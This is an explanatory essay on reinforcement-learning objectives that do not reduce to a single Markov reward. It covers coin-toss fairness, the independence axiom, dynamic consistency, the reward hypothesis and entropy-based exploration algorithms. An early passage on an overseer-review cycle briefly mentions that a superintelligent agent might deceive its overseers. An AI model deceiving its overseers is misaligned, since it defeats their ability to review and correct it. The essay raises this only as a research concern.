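If someone's judgements follow one of these four functions, three answers are enough to identify which. In practice, people will be inconsistent and other functions are possible, so a designer would need to ask many more questions. People might also choose whatever favours their own group, so the designer could ask people who don't know which group they would belong to.

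Answers to questions like these still don't show whether f belongs inside or outside the average. To show that, people would have to compare policies with different patterns of outcomes across runs, such as the clinic's coin toss and option Z. They would also need to know whether the policy would apply to the same villagers for one day or for a hundred.

Some information about whole policies could come from experience after deployment. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent first computes the best policies for all possible functions f, then follows the one that fits its current function. An overseer reviews the results and can change the function. If the agent has already learned policies for the alternatives, it can switch without retraining. An agent that is too uncertain about a trade-off should refer it to the people responsible or shut down safely where possible. Vamplew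 and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for them to understand.

After an incident, reviewers would mostly judge single runs. Someone investigating why a village had no care yesterday has good reason to object to the coin toss, even if both villages have received equal care over the past year. A designer who changed f after every such complaint would gradually move the agent towards maximising the expected minimum. Regular inspections, which Vamplew and colleagues also recommend, would let reviewers judge each village's average care as well.

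## Tossing a coin for one indivisible gift: are these preferences rational?

The clinic that tosses a coin between two villages is much like a parent with one indivisible gift and two children who want it equally. Even if the parent doesn't mind which child gets it, many people would rather toss a coin than give the gift to either child outright. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) raised a case of this kind against Harsanyi, whose weighted sums give the coin toss the same value as giving the gift to either child. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) made it part of a debate about decisions that unfold over time.

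Let J₁ and J₂ be the chances that Anna and Ben, respectively, get the gift. Each is an expected return, with a reward of 1 when that child receives the gift. The parent ranks policies by min(J₁, J₂), which is 0 for always giving the gift to the same child and 0.5 for the coin toss, so the minimum changes both the full ranking and the best policy. If the parent always gives the gift to one of the children, then J₂ = 1 − J₁, and the objective depends on only one expected return. It becomes min(J₁, 1 − J₁), a tent function that peaks at J₁ = 0.5.

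No Markov reward reproduces this ranking. A defender of Markov rewards could accept that but argue that the parent's preference is irrational, so no sensible objective needs to express it. This argument depends mainly on the independence axiom.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person who chooses between lotteries acts as if maximising the average of some number. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". Their theorem uses four axioms, including the two that a cap on expected harm breaks:

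- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b with a > 0 represents the same preference.

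Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to construct u. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. By continuity, any other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing an outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how good the lottery is. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

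This last step treats a gamble over gambles as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* list this as a further axiom called Reduction. Outer nonlinear objectives satisfy it because they depend only on expected returns.

The parent's preferences violate independence. Let A be "Anna gets the gift" and B be "Ben gets the gift". The parent is indifferent between A and B, so independence requires the parent to stay indifferent when each is mixed equally with A. Mixing A with A gives A again, while mixing B with A gives the coin toss, which the parent prefers to A.

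The usual defence of independence splits the mixture into two stages. Suppose a coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it landed heads, Anna gets the gift whatever the parent decides. If it landed tails, the gift goes to whichever child the parent chooses, and the parent is indifferent between Anna and Ben. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reason that adding the same heads branch to both options should therefore leave the parent indifferent. The parent can answer that giving the gift to Ben on tails is valuable because Anna would have got it on heads. On this view, the value of one branch depends on what happens in the other, which the independence axiom forbids.

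### Only three rankings by J satisfy the axioms

With a single reward, the axioms leave very little room. Suppose a ranking depends only on J and satisfies all four axioms. By the theorem there is a utility for policies, and the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' utilities. Policies with the same J tie, so the utility is some function g of J. The expected return of a mixture is also a weighted average, so for any achievable values x and y,

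g(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(y)

Only straight lines have this property, so g(J) = aJ + b. If a is positive, g ranks policies in the same order as J. If a is negative, the order is reversed, and if a is 0, all policies tie. These are the same three rankings that a Markov reward can reproduce.

Any other f(J) must break the independence axiom. Completeness and transitivity hold for any function whose values are numbers, and the following argument doesn't use continuity. Suppose one pair of policies has J values of 0.8 and 0.4, and another has 0.4 and 0. Mixing each policy in the first pair equally with certain failure gives 0.4 and 0.2. Mixing each policy in the second pair equally with a policy whose J is 0.4 gives the same values. Under independence, mixing both options with the same policy never changes which one is preferred, so if the higher J is preferred in one pair, it must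 be preferred in the other. Suitable mixtures connect any two pairs in this way.

A step at 0.5 shows the failure in numbers. Let J be the chance of success, and let f be 1 if J is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise:

| | First policy | Second policy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.6 | 0.4 | First is better |
| J after an equal mixture with certain success | 0.8 | 0.7 | Tie |

The designer prefers the first policy to the second, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with an even chance of certain success. The step function does satisfy continuity as stated above, because it has only two levels, so any policy ranked between two others ties with one of them.

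With several rewards, the same axioms allow only weighted sums, as in the reinforcement-learning version of Harsanyi's theorem. This result requires continuity as well as independence, since a lexicographic ranking satisfies independence and breaks only continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity, preferences are represented by lists of utilities instead of single numbers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) treats such objectives axiomatically for reinforcement learning.

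### After the coin has landed

The main argument against the parent's preference is that a parent who applies the same rule again after each toss will never give either child the gift. Suppose the coin lands heads. Giving the gift to Anna now scores 0, because Ben then has no chance, while another toss scores 0.5, so the parent tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, and the parent would keep tossing even if a neighbour charged a penny each time.

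This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent adopts a plan and later prefers to abandon it, even though the plan covered everything that has happened since.

Planning backwards from the end, the standard remedy for such problems, doesn't recover the right plan. Suppose only one toss is possible. After either heads or tails, giving the gift to either child scores 0. A planner who works backwards therefore values the toss at ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0, the same as giving the gift outright, while the whole plan of tossing and following the coin scores 0.5. The parent is also indifferent between the children at the final step, so they could choose Anna in both cases. Algorithms built on the Bellman equation plan in this way, so they have the same two problems.

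A version with three children removes the ties. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that people value chances at a diminishing rate, so that a half chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Adding up the square roots of the children's expected returns has this property. Suppose the parent can give the gift to a third child, Cara, or toss a coin between Anna and Ben, in which case the winner gets only nine tenths of the gift's value. Giving it to Cara scores √1 = 1. The toss gives Anna and Ben 0.45 each in expectation and scores 2 · √0.45, or 1.34, so the parent tosses. But once the coin has landed, giving the gift to the winner scores √0.9, or 0.95, while giving it to Cara scores 1, so the parent breaks the promise and gives it to Cara.

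A sophisticated parent, who foresees that Cara will get the gift anyway, gives it to her at once and avoids the penalty for tossing the coin. But this plan scores 1, while the plan the parent originally preferred scores 1.34. Planning backwards therefore avoids inconsistency only if the parent gives up the preferred plan.

Bradley and Stefánsson trace the conflict to Reduction and to what they call consequentialism, the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Outer nonlinear objectives always satisfy Reduction, so anyone defending them against this argument has to reject consequentialism in this sense. Keeping part of both assumptions is difficult. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) considers how much of backward planning can be kept in several theories that depart from expected utility. In two important families of these theories, a decision can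 depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

### Keeping to a policy chosen at the start

One reply is that the parent should choose a complete policy before the toss and stick to it. Decision theorists call such an agent resolute. The policy "toss, then follow the coin" has the highest score before the toss, and a resolute parent doesn't reconsider afterwards whether another toss would score higher.

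Many trained agents already work this way. Training compares whole policies by their expected returns from the starting states, and the finished policy selects actions without recomputing f. The policy can also replace the coin by giving the gift to each child with probability one half. The problem returns if the agent plans during a run, for example by searching ahead from its current state and applying f to the options it finds. The designer then has to make the agent evaluate each option as part of a policy that began at the start of the run.

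It can also be unclear which moment counts as the start. Suppose there is a gift every year and Anna won last year's toss. A parent who starts counting this morning tosses again. A parent who started counting last year could have planned to give the second gift to whichever child lost the first toss, since this also gives both children the same expected number of gifts. A parent who made that plan now has to give the gift to Ben. The function f doesn't determine which starting point is right, and a resolute agent can act very differently depending on which one it uses.

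### Counting risks that have already passed

Machina replies that the inconsistency argument begs the question. It assumes "a dynamic version of the very separability" that people with such preferences reject, as Gul and Lantto (1990) quote him in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*. If, before the coin lands, the value of one branch depends on what happens in the other, there is no reason for that dependence to end when the coin lands, because the children did run the risk even though the other branch is no longer possible.

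The parent should therefore keep judging each option by the chances the children had overall. If the parent gives Anna the gift after heads, both children had a chance of ½. If the parent instead tossed again after heads, but still gave Ben the gift after tails, Anna's chance would have been ½ · ½ = ¼ and Ben's ¾. Bradley and Stefánsson use this calculation to explain why the parent should not toss again. Tossing again would lower the minimum chance from ½ to ¼, so the parent declines and the neighbour earns nothing.

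The calculation depends on what the parent would have done after tails. If the parent would have tossed again in that case too, both chances are still one half and a second toss does no harm, apart from any fee. Decisions in a branch that never occurred can thus affect what is right now. The question of whether they should is the subject of Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*

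This makes the parent's behaviour consistent but requires a good deal of memory. Two parents with the same gift, children and options may have to act differently because their histories differ. An agent would need to record the events that could have occurred and what it planned to do in each case. It is also not obvious how far back the record should go, since Anna may have lost earlier tosses that had nothing to do with this gift.

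Machina's reply is stronger if chances are valuable in themselves. For Bradley and Stefánsson, a child benefits from having had a fair chance however the coin lands, and the parent would destroy this benefit by ignoring the result. In the version with Cara, Anna never really had a chance if the parent was always going to give the gift to Cara. On this view, following the coin is still the best choice after the toss, so a parent who looks ahead can count on doing so. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related point about the inconsistency argument in general, which is supposed to show that people who violate independence end up badly off by their own standards. The argument can't show this if people's attitudes to chances are among their ends.

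This defence doesn't cover every outer nonlinear objective. Someone may reasonably value a fair chance for each child, but it is harder to say why a designer who knows the result of a run would value having had an expected return above 0.5 before it. A designer who chose the step function because a regulator requires a success rate of at least one half across many runs has a better explanation. That designer never faces the parent's question, because no single run determines the success rate.

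### Describing the outcome more fully

A third reply keeps the axioms and changes what counts as an outcome. "Ben gets the gift after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the gift because the parent chose him" are different outcomes, and the parent can give the first a higher utility. The parent then maximises expected utility. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which argues for expected utility from consistent choice, requires the consequences to include everything that should affect a decision, such as regret and the decision process itself.

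For a reinforcement learning agent, the fuller description has to go into the state. Suppose the state records how the coin landed, and the reward is 1 for giving the gift to Anna after heads or to Ben after tails:

| Policy after the toss | min(J₁, J₂) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anna on heads, Ben on tails | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ben on heads, Anna on tails | 0.5 | 0 |
| Anna both times | 0 | 0.5 |
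| Ben both times | 0 | 0.5 |

The reward passes the optimum test because it makes a fair policy the only optimum. It fails the ranking test because the second policy is just as fair and comes last. No choice of rewards for the four combinations of coin and child can rank both fair policies above both unfair ones. The expected rewards of the two fair policies always add up to the same total as those of the two unfair policies, since both totals contain each combination once.

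If the parent had agreed beforehand that heads means Anna, ranking the second policy last may be right. Otherwise the outcome has to include the chances, as in "Ben gets the gift, having had a chance of one half". But this chance is a property of the whole policy. A parent who picks at random in their head and a parent who always picks Ben can leave the same record of a run, so remembering past states and actions would not be enough to tell them apart. The designer would have to add the policy's probabilities to the state, and these can take any value between 0 and 1.

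Even where a record of events is enough, the number of possible histories can be very large. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, there are over a million histories after ten steps. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the number by merging histories that end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of all future policies. But he notes that the merged set may be uncountable even when the original set of states is finite.

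Describing outcomes more fully also weakens the independence axiom. If an outcome's description can include the chances that led to it, no pattern of choices between lotteries has to violate the axiom, because the two choices it compares never involve quite the same outcomes. The designer can then still write the objective as an expected utility, but the axiom no longer gives a reason to prefer objectives that are linear when defined over the original, simpler states.

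### What the reward hypothesis requires

Bowling and colleagues turn Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis into a theorem by asking which goals would make it true. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories (sequences of observations and actions). One policy is at least as good as another if the distribution it produces is at least as good at every history length beyond some point.

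The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that a reward exists. They imply a utility u(h) for every history h, and the reward for a new transition can be defined as the resulting change in utility. These rewards add up to the total change in utility over the history, but each may depend on everything that has happened so far.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures A and B, and put the same transition t in front of both. The axiom requires that the strength of the preference between them is then γ(t) times what it was, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. In terms of utility,

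u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Moving the terms with A to one side and those with B to the other gives

u(t, then A) − γ(t) · u(A) = u(t, then B) − γ(t) · u(B)

This quantity is the same whatever future follows, so it depends only on t. If we call it r(t), then u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A), a reward for the current step plus a discounted value for the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has this form if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. They also give an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount from such a preference.

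The fifth axiom can be stated as indifference between two lotteries, so it doesn't assume utilities from the start, even though strengths of preference appear in the formula. For example, suppose γ(t) = 1 and the agent faces A or B with equal probability. The agent must then be indifferent between having t placed before A and having t placed before B, because it goes through t with probability one half either way.

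Two earlier papers reach similar conclusions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom of memorylessness, which lets an agent ignore the past when comparing futures that start from the same state. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier on all later rewards, and a stronger axiom yields plain sums of rewards. Pitis starts from preferences over state-policy pairs. His seven axioms, which include a form of dynamic consistency, allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action and to exceed 1, provided there is discounting in the long run. So even without the coin toss, a fixed discount factor can fail to capture a preference that satisfies the axioms.

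These results show which axiom a goal violates when no single reward can express it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe a task that requires different actions in two states but doesn't specify which action to take in each. Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates the fifth axiom, and later work by Abel and others fixes the violation by adding to the state. The parent's preference violates independence, as constrained problems do, and the table above shows that recording the toss isn't enough to fix this.

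Bowling and colleagues also attribute their example of an agent that dislikes variance to the fifth axiom, and suggest adding information to the state. But if the objective is the mean minus the variance, it also violates independence. A certain 3 scores 3 and a certain 0 scores 0. Mixing each equally with a certain 0 reverses their order, because an equal chance of 3 or 0 scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, while the certain 0 still scores 0. Adding to the state may make the desired policy optimal, but it can't make a single reward reproduce the objective's ranking.

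The theorem supports linear reward only as far as its axioms are convincing. Bowling and colleagues discuss the evidence that people's choices often violate these axioms, and reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This reply works for mistakes that people would correct on reflection, but many people still prefer the coin toss after thinking about it, and regard it as part of what they want. Pitis says he doesn't wish to argue for the classical axioms, apart from asymmetry (the rule that two options can't each be strictly better than the other).

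The practical case for linear reward is stronger. An agent with a Markov reward can split a long problem into steps, ignore risks that have passed, and plan backwards from the end without contradicting itself. Nobody can keep charging it for another toss, either. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* calls expected utility an ideal candidate for reward specification. These are good reasons for a designer to want a linear objective, but they don't show that the people whose goals the designer wants to capture are mistaken.

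### The case for giving up independence

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. It describes the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the one that contributes most to the result. Independence can be replaced by a weaker condition that it implies, betweenness, which requires only that a mixture of two options rank between them, and that it tie with both if they tie with each other. Gul and Lantto show that some natural requirements of consistency over time imply betweenness but not independence.

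With one reward, this weaker condition leaves the same three rankings, because f(J) must still rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level. With two rewards it allows others, such as a fishing company ranking policies by expected catch divided by expected fuel. A mixture of two policies always has a ratio between theirs, but independence fails. A policy with an expected catch of 2 for 1 unit of fuel has a better ratio than one with a catch of 30 for 20 units, 2 against 1.5. If each is mixed equally with a policy that burns 10 units and catches nothing, the first gives a catch of 1 for 5.5 units and the second 15 for 15, so the second has the better ratio.

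Preferring the coin toss also violates betweenness, because the parent ranks the mixture above both of its components. Garrabrant (2022) defends such preferences in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays on methods that maximise a geometric average, or equivalently the average of a logarithm. One such method is Kelly betting, which sets stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm is inside the average, a Kelly bettor maximises an ordinary utility function. The conflict with independence arises when the geometric average is taken over people, or over one person's separate aims, and each contributes an expected utility. With equal weights, this average ranks policies exactly as the product of expected returns does.

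Garrabrant illustrates it with a married couple. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and given only these options they would choose Boston. Bob then hears of a job in California that he would love, and has an 80% chance of getting it. The couple decide that if he doesn't get it they will go to Atlanta, since Bob's wishes already do so well in the plan as a whole. Suppose California is worth 0.2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the other cities are worth what the first two rows show:

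| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| California with 80% chance, otherwise Atlanta | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.197 |
| California with 80% chance, otherwise Boston | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.176 |

Independence requires that if Boston beats Atlanta, the last plan beats the one above it, and it doesn't.

Garrabrant says the couple would refuse an offer to switch to Boston for a penny if the job fell through. They would keep to their plan because Bob had his chance of California, and their concern for fairness extends to possibilities that didn't come about. Garrabrant also thinks they could follow a plan they never made but would have made if they had considered the matter earlier, which is more than a resolute agent needs to do. That makes the problem of the starting point more serious, because if Alice and Bob may imagine any earlier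 moment, each can look for one that favours their own city.

Some critics answer that the couple can have an ordinary utility function if it makes Atlanta more valuable after a failed application. This works only for the probability in the example. If Bob had a 10% chance of the job, the plan with Atlanta would score 0.072 and the plan with Boston 0.092, so the couple would choose Boston after the same failed application. To fit both cases, the utility function would have to depend on how likely the failure was, as well as on the fact that it happened.

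The critics' better point is that if Bob could compensate Alice in some other way, they could move to Boston and both be better off than under the agreement. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can transfer benefits at a fixed rate should maximise a sum. His example assumes that Bob and Alice can't make such transfers, and neither can the two children with one gift.

Whether a couple has preferences at all is also disputable. Two people who each maximise expected utility can agree to toss a coin because the procedure is fair, without either of them valuing the lottery itself above each of its prizes. A designer could likewise leave the toss out of the agent's goal by letting a coin decide which child's reward the agent will maximise. This works for the gift because the right probability is clearly one half. In less symmetrical cases, the designer has to find the probability first, as with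 the coin in the two-action example.

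## Visiting all states evenly: one run or the average of many

The parent tosses a coin to be fair to two children, but an agent may also randomise to see more of its environment. Suppose a robot arrives in an unfamiliar building before anyone has given it a task. A designer who wants data about the whole building could ask it to spread its time as evenly as possible over all the places it can reach.

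The usual measure of evenness is entropy. Let d(s) be the average share of its discounted time that a policy spends in state s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Their entropy is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) · ln d(s)

The entropy of the shares of time an agent spends in each state is 0 if it spends all its time in one state, and is highest, at ln S, if it divides its time equally among all S states. With two states, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.325, while equal shares give ln 2, or 0.693.

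Each share is the expected return from a reward of 1 − γ for every step in that state and 0 elsewhere. Entropy is therefore an outer nonlinear objective f(J₁, …, J_S) with one expected return per state. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that any function of the occupancy measure in a finite environment has this form if the designer uses one reward function per state-action pair. Researchers call the study of such objectives general-utility reinforcement learning, or convex reinforcement learning when the task is to minimise a convex function, such as negative entropy.

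### Two locked rooms

Suppose an agent starts every run at the entrance to two rooms. It enters one, the door locks, and it stays there for the rest of the run. Only time inside the rooms counts. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected shares of time in the two rooms are p and 1 − p. The entropy of these shares is highest, at ln 2, when the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. Always choosing the same room scores 0.

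As in the two-action example, no Markov reward makes this randomising policy the only optimal one. If one room gives more reward than the other, the agent should always enter that room, and if both give the same reward, every policy is optimal. Zahavy and colleagues also use entropy as their example of a goal that no stationary reward can single out.

In this example, entropy therefore changes both the full policy ranking and the best policy. In other environments, a Markov reward can give the same best policy as entropy. If the doors stayed open and only long-run frequencies counted, a reward for changing rooms would make the agent alternate and so spend equal time in each. Even then, no Markov reward would reproduce the full ranking, because under entropy a coin toss between staying left and staying right still ranks above either policy alone.

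### Recomputing the reward after each policy

A designer can still find the best policy with ordinary reinforcement learning by changing the reward as training proceeds. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, build up a mixture of policies as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Run the current mixture and estimate the share of time d(s) it spends in each state.
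3. Set the reward for each state to the slope of the entropy with respect to that state's share, which is −ln d(s) − 1. Rarely visited states get the highest rewards.
4. Use a standard algorithm to find a policy that does well under this reward.
5. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, scale the old weights down by 1 − η, and return to step 2.

Suppose the first policy for the two rooms always goes left and η is 0.1. The right-hand room then has the higher reward, so the next policy always goes right, and the mixture's shares become 0.9 left and 0.1 right. The right-hand room keeps the higher reward until the left-hand share falls to 0.478, after seven additions. The left-hand room then has the higher reward, and the left-hand share moves back and forth between about 0.47 and 0.53. The mixture's entropy stays above 0.691, just short of the maximum of 0.693. A smaller η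 would bring it closer to the maximum but take more additions.

The method works because entropy is concave in the occupancy measure. A straight-line approximation to a concave function never lies below it, so the best policy under the current reward promises a gain at least as large as the remaining shortfall. Adding that policy with weight η secures a fraction η of this gain, minus a loss from the curvature of the function:

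new shortfall ≤ (1 − η) · old shortfall + η² · β

Here β measures the curvature, and errors in steps 2 and 4 add further terms. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because its slope is infinite for a state the agent never visits. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant to d(s) inside the logarithm. Their bound on the number of rounds then grows with the number of states and roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error.

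In preliminary experiments, they applied the method to a simulated car in a valley, a pendulum and a four-legged robot called Ant, using a related measure of evenness. The entropy of the visited states rose steadily in all three. As the mixture grew, Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

Step 2 can take a long time because the agent has to run each new mixture many times. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues (2026) avoid this step by computing the solution for long-run frequencies through repeated updates, much as standard algorithms compute the value of each state. In deterministic grid worlds, their method explored about as well as methods that estimate frequencies from runs.

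### A game between the policy and its reward

Zahavy and colleagues generalise this approach to any convex function f of the occupancy measure, which the agent has to minimise. For exploration, f is the negative entropy. They write f as the highest of many linear functions:

f(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − f*(λ)]

The vector λ assigns a cost to each state and action, and f*(λ) is a correction that depends only on λ. For negative entropy, this correction is ln Σ e^(λ(s)), and the maximum is reached when each state's cost is ln d(s), up to an additive constant. If the agent enters the left-hand room 90% of the time, the costs are −0.105 on the left and −2.303 on the right. The agent's reward is the negative of the cost, so the right-hand room gives the higher reward.

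Minimising f then becomes a game between a policy player, who chooses d to make the bracket small, and a cost player, who chooses λ to make it large. In each round:

1. The cost player chooses λ in response to the occupancy measures of earlier rounds.
2. The policy player trains on the reward −λ, either until it finds the best policy or for a single update.
3. The algorithm records the resulting policy.

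The output is the average of the recorded policies' occupancy measures. A designer can achieve this average by choosing one of the policies at random before each run. If each player's average loss relative to the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds, the distance from the optimum shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Hazan and colleagues' method is a special case of this framework, apart from the exact weights. Its cost player uses the slope of f at the average so far, and its policy player finds the best policy for that cost. The Lagrangian methods for capping expected harm also fit, with a cost player that controls the penalty λ.

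For imitation, f can be the squared distance between the agent's occupancy measure and an expert's. The reward in each round is then proportional to the expert's share minus the agent's share, so it is zero everywhere once the two match.

Reward is enough in the sense that every round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a Markov reward, so a designer can reuse standard algorithms. But the final reward doesn't specify the goal. An imitator trained from scratch on a reward of zero would learn nothing, and an agent with equal rewards for both rooms would have no reason to toss a coin. The function f defines the goal and determines how the rewards change, and the designer has to supply it. The title *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* is therefore a claim about training, and it is compatible with the paper's proof that no stationary reward can express such goals in general.

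### Why an estimated slope is biased

Another approach is to adjust a single policy gradually by following the gradient of the objective. For one expected return J, this gradient is f′(J) · ∇J, and for several returns it is a sum of such terms. An algorithm can estimate ∇J, the ordinary policy gradient, from runs by taking the policy change that would make each action more likely and weighting it by the reward that followed.

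Entropy is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy's action probabilities, so an algorithm that follows the gradient could get stuck at a poor policy. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) proves that its policy gradient method still converges to the best policy.

A further difficulty is that the algorithm doesn't know J. It has to use an estimate Ĵ, the average return over a batch of runs. This estimate is right on average, but f′(Ĵ) generally isn't. Suppose f is the logarithm, so that f′(J) = 1/J, and the return is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Then J = 2 and the true slope is 0.5:

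| Runs in the batch | Average of 1/Ĵ | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.517 | 0.017 |

Underestimating J by a given amount raises 1/Ĵ more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In standard reinforcement learning, f′ is constant, so this bias doesn't arise.

With a single reward and an increasing f, the bias does little harm because the slope only affects the length of each step, provided that the algorithm uses separate runs to estimate ∇J. With several rewards, the bias distorts the trade-off between them. Suppose one group's return is 1 or 3, as above, and another group's is always 2. Both expected returns are 2, so the sum of logarithms should give the groups equal weight. But with one run per batch, the first group gets an average weight of 0.667 and the second gets 0.5, only because the first group's returns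 vary more.

Ganesh and Aggarwal show how the bias shrinks with the number of runs B in a batch. If f′ is smooth, errors above and below J largely cancel and the bias falls as 1/B, as in the table. If f′ may have corners, the bias is guaranteed to fall only as 1/√B. Earlier methods therefore needed about 1/ε² runs at every step to keep the bias below ε, and about 1/ε⁴ samples in total. Reducing the error tenfold would take 10,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times in standard reinforcement learning.

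Their remedy gives the bias of a very large batch at a small average cost:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let Q be the number of tosses.
2. Collect 2^Q runs. If this exceeds a maximum, such as 1,024, collect one run instead and use its slope as the estimate.
3. Otherwise, compute the slope from all 2^Q runs and from the first half of them, and multiply the difference by 2^Q.
4. Add the result to the slope from the first run alone.

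Each value of Q has probability 1/2^Q, which cancels the multiplication in step 3. On average, the estimate is therefore the slope from one run, plus the change from one run to two, plus the change from two to four, and so on up to 1,024. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the average slope from 1,024 runs. The algorithm needs only about 10 runs on average, because each of the ten possible batch sizes contributes 2^Q · 1/2^Q = 1 run to the average. Each estimate is much noisier than one from a real batch of 1,024, so the algorithm takes smaller steps.

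With this estimator, Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough, which matches the rate for standard reinforcement learning up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that if f′ is smooth, ordinary batches achieve the same rate.

The sum of logarithms meets their conditions as long as every expected return stays above some positive number. The minimum doesn't meet them because its slopes change abruptly when a different group becomes the worst off. Entropy must be modified to handle shares of zero, as in Hazan and colleagues' method. The bounds also grow with the number of expected returns, which for entropy is the number of states.

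*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a guarantee for environments too large for a table of states, but it applies to a mixture of policies. The paper compares this with a method whose guarantee covers the final policy and explicit constraints but needs about 1/ε⁶ samples.

### What a single run sees

A guarantee for a mixture applies to averages over runs. In the locked rooms, the coin toss scores the full ln 2, although each run sees only one room. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that optimising the entropy of average visits implicitly assumes an infinite number of runs. They propose an objective for n runs. The agent runs its policy n times, and its score is the entropy of the pooled visits, averaged over many such batches. With n = 1 this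 is the inner form of the objective, and as n grows it approaches the outer form.

For the coin toss between two locked rooms, the scores are:

| Number of runs | Average entropy of the pooled visits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 0.640 |
| 100 | 0.688 |
| No limit | 0.693 |

With n = 1, every policy scores 0, so the objective gives the agent no reason to toss the coin. From n = 2 onwards, the coin toss ranks above both of the policies it mixes, which breaks the independence axiom. (A language model that gives a batch of answers to one question also faces an objective for a fixed number of runs.)

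If the doors are open, the single-run objective favours an agent that visits both rooms in every run, which can require memory. Suppose a hallway connects the two rooms and a run lasts six steps. An agent that starts in the hallway can spend two steps in each place by going left, staying for a step, returning to the hallway, going right, and staying for a step. When it returns to the hallway, it has to remember which room it has visited. A policy that depends only on the current state would have to choose at random, and would sometimes enter the same room twice.

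Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove that a deterministic policy with memory is always enough to do as well as possible in a single run, while policies without memory generally do worse. They also prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. For example, if a run has exactly as many steps as there are states, a perfectly even run has to visit every state once, and finding such a route through a network is a classic hard problem. For the average over many runs, finding the best policy is a convex optimisation problem.

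In their paper on common assumptions, Mutti and colleagues compare the best policy for one run with the best policy for the average in three small environments. In the exploration test, with three states and runs of six steps, the best policy for one run used memory to spread its visits evenly in every run. The policy that was best on average randomised its actions in all three states and often produced uneven runs. In an imitation test, an expert spent a third of its time in one state and two thirds in the other. The policy with memory matched this exactly in each run of 12 steps, while the other matched it only on average. A test with risky investments gave a similar result. The policy with memory was optimal for the measure they used, so it was bound to score at least as well, and the tests mainly show the size of the gap.

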